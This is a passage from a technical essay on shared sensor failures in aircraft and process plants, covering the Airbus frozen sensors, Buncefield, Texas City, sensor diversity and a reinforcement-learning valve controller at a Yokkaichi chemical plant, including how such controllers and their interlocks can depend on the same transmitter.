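EASA had known about this danger for two years. Its *AD 2012-0264-E* (2012) followed an incident in which all the sensors on an A330, a larger Airbus, stuck during a climb. It warned that two or three sensors blocked at the same angle could trigger the protection, and that pilots might be unable to counteract it. Investigators suspected the conical plates on which the sensors were mounted. Airbus wrote an emergency procedure for A320-family aircraft with similar plates, and EASA told airlines to delete the procedure once they had fitted flat plates.

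Another order gave airlines five months from February 2013 to remove the conical plates, so the procedure should have been gone from the manuals by late 2014. The Lufthansa crew found nothing in their handbook that fit their situation. In hindsight, the regulator had dealt with one cause of blocked sensors but had not changed the comparison between sensors that made the blockages dangerous.

After the Lufthansa incident, EASA's *AD 2014-0266-E* (2014) made compulsory a new emergency procedure in which pilots switch off two of the three air data units. This disables the protection without requiring pilots to work out which sensor is right.

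In May 2015 EASA also ordered airlines to replace certain sensors that seemed more vulnerable to bad weather. Airlines had to remove one make from the captain's and first officer's positions but could keep it in the standby position. This probably made freezing less likely. But the computers calculate with the captain's and first officer's sensors, which were now of the same make. If those two froze together, they could still outvote the standby sensor, whatever its make.

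In 2016 the American regulator, the FAA, required new software that improved the comparison itself by better detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. FlightGlobal reports that the first improved version for the A330 missed some blockages and Airbus had to revise it.

### What applies to a process plant

A plant with 2oo3 voting has the same basic weakness, because two transmitters stuck at a normal reading can block a trip. The Airbus incidents also point to a risk in repairs. When a deviation alarm sounds in a plant, the natural response is to send a technician to the transmitter that reads differently from the other two. If that is the working one, and the technician adjusts it to match, the plant loses its last correct reading. Checking all three against an independent gauge would be safer.

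Perpignan also shows how one maintenance job can make several sensors fail. A plant runs a similar risk when one technician services three transmitters on the same afternoon using the same mistaken procedure. Spreading the work over several weeks would leave time for the first transmitter's readings to diverge from the others before those were serviced too. This would not have helped at Bilbao, where the investigators found no maintenance error.

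In both incidents, the plainest sign of a fault was that the readings had stopped changing. At Perpignan, two readings stayed constant for 40 minutes while the aircraft climbed, descended and slowed almost to a stall. At Bilbao, two readings had been constant for more than six minutes before the nose dropped. Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* points out more generally that computers can also compare a reading with what should be happening at that stage of the flight.

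A plant can do much the same by setting an alarm for a level reading that stays perfectly still while the flows in and out are changing. Heavy smoothing in a transmitter can cause false alarms by making a healthy reading look frozen. The alarm also won't catch drift, because a drifting reading still fluctuates.

The Bilbao incident has a less direct counterpart in process plants. Most trip limits are fixed, so a transmitter stuck at a normal value cannot cause a false trip. It could if the plant calculated the limit from another quantity, as Airbus calculates AlphaProt from the Mach number.

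The comparison with aircraft does not extend to how a plant should respond when sensors disagree, because a plant can usually stop. It can count a suspect transmitter as a vote to trip, close the feed valve and investigate with the process at rest, though it loses some production. An aircraft at 31,000 feet has no equivalent safe state, so its computers have to choose a reading and keep flying. Rejecting the reading that disagrees with the others makes sense there, since a single failure is much more common than two matching ones. A plant that can shut down safely has less reason to adopt that rule.

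## Buncefield and Texas City: different instruments that failed together

The frozen Airbus sensors all worked on the same principle, so the same ice could stop two of them. The usual remedy is sensor diversity, because an instrument of another type should not fail under the same conditions, but it did not prevent two industrial disasters in 2005. At both Buncefield and Texas City, a vessel overflowed after its level gauge went wrong and a separate high-level device did not respond.

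### A stuck gauge and an unlocked lever

At 18:50 on 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank could hold 6 million litres. Supervisors did the work of a controller. They watched the level on an automatic gauge and relied on its alarms to know when to act.

*Buncefield* (2011), by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environment regulators), describes what followed. The gauge stuck at 03:05, so its display stayed below all three alarm levels while the petrol kept rising. A separate high-level switch, the tank's trip, should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it did nothing. At 05:37 petrol began spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded soon after 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The neighbouring industrial estate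 was almost empty at the time.

The two instruments worked differently. The gauge used a motor to keep a small weight at the surface of the liquid, and measured the length of wire let out. The switch responded only when the floating deck on the petrol reached the top of the tank and lifted a hanging weight. The weight then raised a magnet, which operated an electrical contact.

Technicians could test the switch without filling the tank. They raised a lever, which lifted the magnet and set off the alarm, then returned the lever to horizontal and locked it there with a padlock. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the floating deck could no longer operate the switch. The lower position was there only because the same model could also detect low levels, and it was not needed on Tank 912.

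Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, left the padlock off, seemingly because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained the padlock's purpose. After each test the lever was either in the lower position or free to fall into it. A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the switch disabled until the next test. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

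The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called Motherwell. Nobody found the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

Even a working trip would not have adequately protected the tank with a gauge this unreliable. If one sticking in 20 went unnoticed until the tank was full, 50 stickings a year would place 2.5 demands a year on the switch. If the switch had a PFD of 0.05, which is within SIL 1, the tank would overflow about once in eight years, compared with about once every five months with the switch disabled.

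The gauge and the switch failed through different mechanisms, so a strict count of common-cause failures might leave Buncefield out. But the Competent Authority traces both failures to the same poor management. One contractor looked after both instruments, staff did not log faults properly, and managers never considered the implications of both being unreliable. The two failures also didn't need to be linked in time, because a trip that is nearly always out of service will probably be out of service when the gauge sticks.

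### A reading that fell while the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed into a pipe at the top, the relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

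The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board later calculated the true levels, which appear in the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007):

| Time | Display | Level according to the display | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
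| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter used a displacer, a body that hangs in the liquid and weighs less as the liquid rises around it. Once the liquid covers the displacer, a further rise adds no lift, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. In the CSB's tests, the covered displacer read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. The liquid in the tower had a relative density of 0.67 when cold and about 0.55 at the temperature in the base of the tower that day. The hot reading was therefore about

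0.55 / 0.705 = 78%

which matches the display at 13:04. As the furnace heated the liquid, its density fell and the reading fell too. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right.

A separate high-level switch should have sounded an alarm at 2.4 metres, but worn and misaligned parts had probably jammed it. Like the transmitter, it used a displacer, so the two instruments at Texas City were less diverse than the pair at Buncefield. Staff had reported the switch as faulty several times in two years. Leaks in the isolation valves, which cut each instrument off from the tower, had prevented repairs to both. Workers replaced the transmitter's valves during the shutdown, but supervisors postponed repairing the transmitter until after the restart.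 The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years.

The tower had no automatic trip for high level, so even a working high-level switch would only have alerted the operators. Its furnace had a trip for low flow, but that protected the furnace tubes.

The operator had closed the tower's outlet valve by hand, partly because of a misunderstanding about where to send the liquid, and the falling reading gave no reason to reopen it. The start-up procedure called for automatic control with a set point of 50%. The display never fell below 78% while the tower was filling, so a controller would have opened the outlet. The transmitter therefore did not cause the overfilling in the way a stuck transmitter does in an automatic loop.

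### Which shared causes diversity removes

Instruments can differ in several ways, and each protects against a different shared cause.

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | What could still defeat both instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring principle | A condition that misleads one type of sensor, such as a change in density | A blockage in a shared tapping |
| Manufacturer | A design or software fault in one make | A liquid unsuited to the principle both makes use |
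| Tapping point | A plugged or frozen connection | A wrong density entered for both |
| Measured quantity | Errors peculiar to measuring level | One technician's repeated mistake |
| Maintenance team | A mistake that one team repeats | Wrong instructions from the manufacturer |

At Texas City, buying the second displacer from another manufacturer would not have corrected an error caused by density. A radar gauge could have avoided the error because it times an echo from the surface. The measurement principle also matters because it can be wrong for the vessel, as it was with the nine level transmitters in the Norwegian records.

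Measuring a different quantity would have given an even clearer warning. The CSB suggests a pressure transmitter at the bottom of the tower as one option. Assuming an average relative density of 0.6, 48 metres of liquid adds about 2.8 bar at the bottom, compared with 0.14 bar for 2.4 metres, so a 20% error in the density would hardly have mattered.

Such an instrument still needs maintenance. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled after a newly installed level transmitter failed. Pressure indicators on the tower could have given a warning, but they were not working either.

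Separate maintenance teams might have helped at Buncefield, because a second contractor could have questioned why the gauge kept sticking. But that contractor could easily have made the same mistake about the padlock, since TAV had not told its customers what the padlock was for.

### A separate beta factor for each sensor

It is hard to put a number on the benefit of diversity. The ordinary beta factor treats all the sensors in a group as alike. Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, a preprint, instead gives each sensor its own value, βᵢ, the probability that sensor i fails if a common-cause event occurs. For three sensors, the probability that at least two fail in such an event is

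β_eff = β₁β₂ + β₁β₃ + β₂β₃ − 2β₁β₂β₃

Nero considers a mechanical switch with a β of 4%, a digital transmitter with 8% and an analogue sensor with 5%. The formula gives an effective β of 0.89% for this combination. If all three sensors had the average value of 5.7%, the result would be 0.93%, so using separate values lowers it by about 4%. The reduction ranges from 4% to 28% across Nero's three example systems, the largest of which has 12 sensors.

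This range comes from comparing two formulas, not from observing that diverse sensors fail together less often. When the average is fixed and the values are small, making the values unequal always lowers the calculated chance that two sensors fail together. An analyst who had cautiously used 8% for all three sensors would see a reduction of about half.

More seriously, the formula treats the sensors' failures as independent once the common-cause event has happened. It assumes this even for identical sensors, so it can't measure how much diversity helps.

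The assumption also gives three identical sensors with a βᵢ of 5% an effective β of only 0.725%, whereas the plain beta-factor model would use 5%. The two betas are defined differently, but Nero suggests the IEC checklist as one source for βᵢ. An engineer who put a checklist value into the formula without adjusting it could calculate a common-cause failure rate about seven times lower with no change to the plant.

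Even if the 28% reduction is accurate, it would be modest. For the control and trip transmitters in the earlier calculation, it would lower β from 15% to 10.8% and the accident rate from once in 1,500 years to about once in 2,100.

### Checking the level against the flows

A mass balance can expose a stuck gauge without another level sensor. Whatever flows into a vessel and does not flow out must still be inside. If the density is constant, the check can use volumes:

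discrepancy = (inflow − outflow) × time − measured change in volume

The discrepancy should stay close to zero. A large one means a flowmeter or the level gauge is wrong, or the vessel is leaking.

At Buncefield, petrol kept flowing into the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour after the gauge stuck, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). With no outflow and an alarm limit of 120 cubic metres, or 2% of the tank's capacity, the check would have raised an alarm after 13 minutes, at about 03:18, more than two hours before the overflow.

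The supervisors could not do this calculation because they had no flow reading for that pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The depot also needed to account for outflow, since a tank could be supplying road tankers while it filled. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

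At Texas City the flow readings were available, although one was wrong. The feed was about 20,000 barrels a day, and the outlet meter showed 4,100 even though the valve was shut. The difference of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 cubic metres an hour, would raise the level in a tower 3.8 metres across by more than 9 metres an hour and cross the transmitter's whole span in about 10 minutes. Instead, the level reading slowly fell. An alarm for frozen readings would not have gone off, because the reading kept changing.

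The operator's display showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them. British regulators had recommended summaries of this balance in 1997, after a similar tower overfilled at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales.

The balance has to use mass when the temperature changes. Late in the Texas City start-up, more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it, but the level kept rising because the hot liquid expanded.

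Small flowmeter errors also add up. An error of 1% at Buncefield's flow rate is 5.5 cubic metres an hour, which would set off the 120-cubic-metre alarm after 22 hours even with a perfect gauge. A plant can avoid this false alarm by restarting the calculation every hour or two, but then it will miss slow drift in the gauge. If the gauge drifted by 1% of the tank's capacity a month, its error would grow by only 0.08 cubic metres an hour, far less than the flowmeter's error.

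A gauge that sticks while inflow and outflow are equal produces no discrepancy either. In the earlier example of a level transmitter stuck at 52%, the mass balance would start to reveal the fault once the controller began draining the vessel. A mass balance is a simple model used as an extra sensor, so it is only as independent as the flowmeters it relies on.

### What diversity costs

Each additional type of instrument needs its own spare parts, test procedure and training. An unfamiliar device also gives technicians more chances to make mistakes, like the padlock error at Buncefield. A plant that cannot maintain two kinds of level sensor properly may be safer with one kind that its technicians understand well.

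Gauges that work on different principles can also disagree when neither is faulty. Suppose a tank holds 10 metres of liquid, and one gauge calculates the level from the pressure at the bottom while another uses radar. If warm weather lowers the density by 5%, the pressure gauge reads 9.5 metres and the radar still reads 10. A deviation alarm set at 0.3 metres would sound on every warm day. Raising the limit to 0.7 metres would stop the false alarms, but a real fault could then grow more than twice as large before the alarm sounded. The plant could correct for density using a temperature reading, but a faulty thermometer would then affect the level reading too.

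Because of the same disagreement, engineers have to set the trip limit low enough to be safe with the gauge that reads lowest, which brings the limit closer to the normal level and causes more needless shutdowns.

Operators who hear frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. At Texas City, an alarm driven by the level transmitter sounded at 03:09 and stayed active for the ten hours until the explosion. The operators routinely filled the tower past the alarm level during start-ups, so they took the alarm as normal.

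## A reinforcement-learning controller at a Japanese chemical plant

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, based on the column's liquid level and the heat available. Since 2022, a controller that learned the task in a simulator has adjusted the valves instead. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022.

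The two companies report good results. They don't say which transmitters the controller and the plant's interlocks read, although the choice of transmitters largely determines how well the interlocks protect the column against a false measurement.

### Two valves and a liquid level

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the level steady, because fluctuations can spoil the product. They also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain, snow or a sudden change in temperature could upset the balance.

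Staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with ordinary controllers and with advanced process control, which can coordinate several valves. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that the company deliberately chose a task that still needed frequent manual work.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. For this column, a simple reward might be

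reward = −(level − target)² − k × steam used

where a larger k makes the controller accept bigger swings in level to save steam. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to the method.

Yokogawa and the plant's staff built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it, because a controller learning on the real column would have to try bad valve movements there. Engineers then examined the controller's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its actions or if the energy saving was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

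The controller first ran the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It worked for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. After a maintenance shutdown the trial continued for about a year, and in March 2023 the companies announced that they had formally adopted the controller, according to Yokogawa (2023). Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said that it kept the level within 5% of the target and that they hoped to reach 2%. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

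### What the operating record can show

These accounts come from the companies. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and the interview in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* is with a Yokogawa vice president.

The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the companies' 2023 announcement, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam were a third of the column's total, for example, the overall saving would be about 13%.

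The companies' accounts also differ slightly on how much the controller changed. In the 2023 announcement, they say the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and they present this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa also describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if engineers revised the model for other reasons, but then the plant changes were a weaker test of its robustness than the announcement suggests.

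Four years of steady production is good evidence that the controller can handle seasons, changes in feed and ordinary disturbances, but much weaker evidence that it can handle sensor faults. In the Norwegian records, level transmitters had about 4.4×10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, or 0.039 per year. At that rate, a single transmitter has an 86% chance of going four years without one, so the controller may well never have received a false level reading of this kind.

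Sakura reports no "model-related problems" in those four years, a description that might not cover a faulty transmitter anyway.

### The transmitters behind the interlocks

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks active. Interlocks, which include trips, automatically block a dangerous operation or stop equipment. Rule-based limits also constrained the controller, and operators could switch it off.

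This arrangement is sensible if the controller makes a bad decision from good data. If a measurement is false, the protection depends on whether the interlocks have their own transmitters, which is unclear from the companies' accounts.

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) comes closest to describing the controller's inputs. It covers the stage of the project when operators still made the decisions, and lists the feed to the column, the temperature and the amount of product as examples of inputs. The examples do not include the level, though a controller that holds the level presumably needs it. A diagram shows separate inputs for the learned controller and the interlocks, but the document uses the same general layout for all seven of its projects, so the diagram is weak evidence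 of how the Yokkaichi plant is wired.

If the column's level control and its low-level trip shared a transmitter, several of the safeguards would be weaker than they look because they would depend on the same transmitter. If it gave a false reading, a rule that stops the controller when the level gets too low would act on that reading. Switching back to ordinary control, which plant staff said they would do if things went wrong, would give another controller the same reading, and an operator who took over by hand would see it on the display.

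Limits on the valves would still help, because they don't depend on the transmitter's reading. The ministries' summary lists such a limit on the learned controller's output. In the refinery heater with the frozen flow signal, a minimum valve opening that normally passed 45 cubic metres an hour would have kept the flow above the trip point of 40, but it would not have helped if the feed pump had failed.

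The old routine also included an informal check, because an operator who adjusted valves every 15 minutes looked at the instruments 96 times a day and might notice that a reading had stopped moving. During the first 35 days of direct control, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they should stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. After years of good results, they have understandably become comfortable with it, so an odd valve movement is now less likely to make anyone suspect a fault.

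Learning could change the effects of a faulty transmitter in at least four ways. The next four sections are inferences, and the companies report none of these problems at Yokkaichi.

### Running closer to a limit

Plants often earn more when they run near a limit, where throughput is higher or energy costs are lower. They keep some distance from it because the process fluctuates. A controller that reduces the fluctuations lets the plant move its set point closer to the limit.

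Suppose the pressure in the earlier drift example swings by 0.9 bar either side of the set point. With a set point of 28.0 bar, the peaks reach 28.9, just below the trip point of 29.0. If a learned controller cuts the swings to 0.1 bar, the plant can raise the set point to 28.8 with the same peaks. But this uses up most of the margin that also protected it against drift. With the transmitter drifting low by 0.1 bar a month, the average true pressure passes the trip point and the design limit much sooner:

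| Set point (bar) | Passes the trip point, 29.0 bar | Passes the design limit, 30.0 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 28.0 | Month 10 | Month 20 |
| 28.4 | Month 6 | Month 16 |
| 28.8 | Month 2 | Month 12 |

With a test every six months, a plant running at 28.8 bar would spend four of those six months above its trip point and peak at 29.4 bar. Staying below the trip point would require a test every two months.

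The effect comes from the set point, and any controller good enough to justify raising the set point would produce it too. Still, an optimizer rewarded for output or energy savings will move towards a limit unless someone stops it. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) warns that pushing operating conditions to the limit may impair stability, and suggests restricting the range of the learned system's output.

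Steadier control can also hide a stuck transmitter. In the earlier example of a deviation alarm with a 5-point limit, suppose the transmitter is stuck at 52%. Swings of 5 points around a 50% target sometimes take the level down to 45% and set off the alarm. If the swings shrink to 2 points, the alarm doesn't go off. Staff at Yokkaichi want tighter control to reduce the operators' workload, and they don't mention moving the target. A plant that steadies its control this way should probably tighten its deviation alarms too.

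### One transmitter and many valves

In a simple control loop, a false reading moves one valve, but a learned controller may use every measurement to set every valve. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, a 2023 paper, uses a simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, with 41 measurements and 12 quantities that the controllers adjust. Twelve simple loops would have 12 direct paths from a measurement to an adjustment, while a controller that used every measurement for every adjustment would have 41 × 12 = 492.

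For a small error eⱼ in measurement j, the immediate change in valve i is roughly

Δuᵢ = Kᵢⱼ × eⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ is the controller's sensitivity to that measurement. Conventional multivariable control spreads errors in the same way, and the Yokkaichi plant already used it elsewhere. But in a simple linear controller, K is a fixed table that an engineer can read. In a neural network it can change with the operating point, so a fault that barely moves a valve in summer might move it a long way in winter.

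Kenexis's argument for sharing transmitters in the backflow example is harder to make for such a controller. Under IEC 61511, the plant would have to consider every valve and motor that the reading can influence. It could do part of this in a simulator by adding an error to one measurement at a time and recording which valves and motors respond.

Extra measurements can also make the controller less sensitive to one bad transmitter. Suppose it judges the pressure partly from the transmitter, with weight w, and partly from other instruments that are accurate. In the notation of the drift example, with true pressure x, transmitter error b and set point r, the controller settles where

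w(x + b) + (1 − w)x = r

which gives

x = r − wb

An ordinary loop has w = 1. If w is 0.3, a drift of 0.1 bar a month raises the true pressure by 0.03 bar a month, and a vessel starting at 28.0 bar takes about 67 months instead of 20 to reach the design limit.

The fault also becomes easier to see. After ten months the true pressure is 28.3 bar but the transmitter reads 27.3, well below the set point of 28.0. In an ordinary loop the display would still show 28.0.

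A trip that uses the same transmitter doesn't get this benefit. In month 10 it still acts only at a true pressure of 30.0 bar. The other measurements make the controller less likely to create the demand, but they don't fix the trip.

Plants can use the disagreement more deliberately. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, mentions a method that predicts the readings of faulty sensors from healthy ones. This method needs redundant sensing, and adding more instruments doesn't help if they carry no independent information about the pressure.

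### Choosing the point that reads lowest

An optimizer compares many ways of running a plant. If measurement errors differ among them, it will tend to choose one that the errors make look better than it is.

Suppose ten operating points have the same true pressure and earn the same profit, and the optimizer chooses the one with the lowest pressure reading. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, the lowest reading will on average be about 0.8 bar (1.54 standard deviations) below the true pressure.

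| Operating points compared | Average error of the lowest reading (bar) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 |
| 10 | −0.8 |
| 100 | −1.3 |

A constant drift has no such effect. If the transmitter reads 0.5 bar low everywhere, the ranking of the points stays the same, and the reading at the chosen point is 0.5 bar too low, like all the others. Selection matters only if the error varies between operating points, as it did at Texas City, where the level reading changed with the density of the liquid. Random noise also varies, but averaging 100 independent readings at each point would cut the 0.8 bar to 0.08 bar.

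A separate trip transmitter is especially useful here. If its errors are independent of the control transmitter's, its average error at the chosen point is zero, because the optimizer did not use its readings to choose that point. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the trip transmitter will read about 0.4 bar too low on average, compared with 0.8 bar for a trip that shares the control transmitter.

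An optimizer can exploit a model's errors in the same way. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a vinyl acetate plant and trained two kinds of model on its data. One kind kept the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the reaction rates. The other learned the plant's behaviour entirely from data. Both reproduced the plant's measurements accurately.

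The researchers then used each model to find the most profitable feed rates, recycling and temperature. The simulated plant had one best operating point, but the models had many "phantom optima", which looked best only in the model. Operating at the points chosen by the worst of the partly physical models lost close to 30% of the profit, and operating at those chosen by the purely data-driven model lost more than 50%.

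Wrong models caused these financial losses, and the sensors were not at fault. Noise did not fully explain the losses, because even with perfect data, further training could move a model from the correct optimum to a worse one. The study therefore supports the selection effect only indirectly, but it shows that an accurate fit to past data is a poor guarantee once an optimizer starts choosing new operating points.

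The ministries' summary lists a year of past plant data as the test data for the Yokkaichi controller. The later trial on the real column was a much stronger test because it measured the effects of the controller's actions.

### Training without sensor faults

The Yokkaichi controller learned from simulator data. In a basic simulator, the level reading is the simulated level, perhaps with some noise, so a controller trained there never receives a reading that stays at 52% while the vessel drains. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) states that a learned model will be incorrect if its training data leaves out important cases. The companies don't say whether their simulator included faulty transmitters.

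An engineer can work out how an ordinary loop will respond to a fault, as in the earlier level example. A learned controller's response depends partly on whether it calculates a valve position or a valve movement. If it calculates a position from each set of readings, a stuck level reading with otherwise steady readings gives a fixed position, and the true level slowly rises or falls with any imbalance between the flows. If it calculates a movement, it may keep moving the valve. At 1 percentage point every 15 minutes, a half-open valve would be fully open in 12.5 hours.

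Other readings will change as the vessel drains and may form a combination that never occurred in training. The controller could respond appropriately by luck or do something no engineer expected.

Fault-free training also affects the weight w. If the transmitter and the other instruments always agree in the simulator, every value of w earns the same reward, and training has no reason to prefer a safe one. Adding ordinary noise can make things worse. If the transmitter's noise is 0.05 bar and the noise in the estimate from the other instruments is 0.2 bar, the most accurate combination gives the transmitter a weight of

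0.2² / (0.2² + 0.05²) = 0.94

The controller would then rely almost entirely on the more precise instrument and follow nearly all of its drift.

Developers can address much of this by including stuck, drifting and biased transmitters in the simulator. The controller might then learn to give a reading less weight when other instruments contradict it. But it can only learn about faults that the simulator includes, and it may become more cautious in normal operation.

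Another project in the ministries' summary, by ENEOS Corporation and the software company Preferred Networks, requires its system to warn operators when the plant is outside the range of the training data. Such a warning might alert them to the stuck level, though a slow drift could stay inside that range for months.

Controllers that continue to learn in operation may also learn from faulty sensor readings. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed reinforcement-learning system that sets the chilled-water valves of buildings every five minutes, within fixed safety limits, and retrains every night on the building's own data. If a sensor in such a system drifted slowly, the false readings would enter the training data, and the controller might come to treat them as normal. In a building's cooling system, the consequences would be fairly mild.

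### Experiments with faulty sensors

Few tests of learned process controllers seem to include accidental sensor faults. *From Detection to Action*, a June 2026 paper, tests AI agents that adjust the set points of a simulated chemical reactor after a fault. However, the faults are fouling, a weakening pump and a cooling valve stuck closed, so the agents still receive correct measurements.

Other recent work shows that controllers that aren't learned can also follow a bad sensor. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) studies a device that uses electric current to split water. If the control design ignores a sensor fault, the measured current reaches the set point but the true current does not. The drift equations for a pressure loop give the same result. The paper proposes estimating the fault and correcting for it.

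There is also evidence that sensor errors can matter less than one would expect. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days. It compared a simple controller, which increased ventilation when its carbon dioxide reading reached 1,000 parts per million, with an ideal controller that always had the true value.

With normal drift and noise, the two made different decisions 2.59% of the time. With eight times the drift, they differed 7.00% of the time. Yet air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Smoothing each sensor's signal by taking the median of its last three readings raised the disagreement rate in normal conditions to 6.31%, with no real benefit.

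This is a good reason not to assume that every sensor error causes harm, but it applies poorly to a safety trip. In the normal-drift runs, unnecessary ventilation and missed ventilation were almost equally common, at 1.31% and 1.29% of decisions, so their effects could cancel out in the averages. In a pressure vessel, months of readings that are too high do not make up for a low reading that stops the trip from acting when the pressure is dangerous. The simulated building also had no limit beyond which something would burst, and its controller used a fixed threshold and involved no learning.

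A developer could test the effect of sharing a transmitter directly, without much difficulty, by training a controller in a simulator and then freezing or biasing each transmitter in turn, once with a separate trip transmitter and once with a shared one. The developer would measure how often the true pressure or level passed the limit without a trip, and compare this with the results for an ordinary controller under the same faults.

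### Official guidance on independent measurements

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences industrial control, because problems can escalate before operators notice, and they advise limiting such control where no human is involved.

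The agencies also come close to recommending an independent measurement. They say that plants where AI is changing the control logic should use "safety thresholds, alternative sensor output, or state changes" to create points where a human can intervene. They suggest training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, such as vibration and temperature sensors, and against their own senses.

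Because the recommendation says "or", a plant could choose a safety threshold and apply it to the same transmitter that the AI uses. If that transmitter falsely showed a normal value, the threshold would not be triggered and the human would have no reason to act. The advice is voluntary, and CISA and its partners don't specify how different an alternative sensor has to be. A reasonable interpretation would be a sensor that measures a different quantity at a different tapping.

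The ISO/IEC technical report approaches the subject from functional safety. It provides information for developers but sets no binding requirements. It covers conventional safety functions for equipment controlled by AI, as at Yokkaichi, and has sections on using supervision to keep a system within safe limits and on redundancy and diversity.

The Japanese guideline has the closest connection to the case. The committee that wrote it included both a Yokogawa manager and the ENEOS Materials production chief who later worked on the controller. Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the company used the guideline to verify the model.

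The Liaison Council's guideline does not allow a learned component to carry a safety function rated SIL 2 or higher. It defines independent safety systems as those that keep equipment safe "regardless of the input, processing, and output" of the learned system. Taken literally, this definition excludes a trip that reads the controller's transmitter, because a false input can disable the trip. But the guideline leaves hardware reliability and dangerous hardware failures to the existing safety standards.

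This gap could matter because the guideline gives credit for independent safety systems. If a learned controller acts directly on a plant and a mistake could seriously injure someone, the simple rating table gives no level and requires a full safety assessment. But if independent safety systems mean that no injury or significant loss is expected, the table gives level 0, which requires only standard quality control.

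A company could therefore justify modest requirements for its controller by citing interlocks that fail when the controller's transmitter fails. Whether this applies at Yokkaichi depends on how the column's level instruments are wired, which an engineer with the plant's drawings could probably check in an afternoon.

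## A soft sensor that relies on the trip's own transmitter

A learned controller or optimizer can depend on a trip's transmitter without reading it directly. This happens when one of its inputs comes from a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements, and the trip's transmitter supplies one of those measurements. On an operator's display, the estimate looks like any other reading and doesn't show which transmitters were used to calculate it.

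### Building a soft sensor

Plants rarely have instruments that continuously measure a product's quality or concentration. Technicians take samples instead, and the laboratory result may arrive hours later. An optimizer that adjusts the plant every few minutes needs a value sooner, so it uses an estimate.

Developers build a soft sensor from past laboratory results, called labels, and the plant's readings from the period before each sample. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) includes a test on a simulated penicillin fermentation. The models estimate the penicillin concentration from the last 24 hours of readings of 23 variables, recorded every 12 minutes. The 24 training batches supply only 451 labels, about 19 per batch.

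The developers then fit a model to these data. The simplest is a linear regression:

estimate = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

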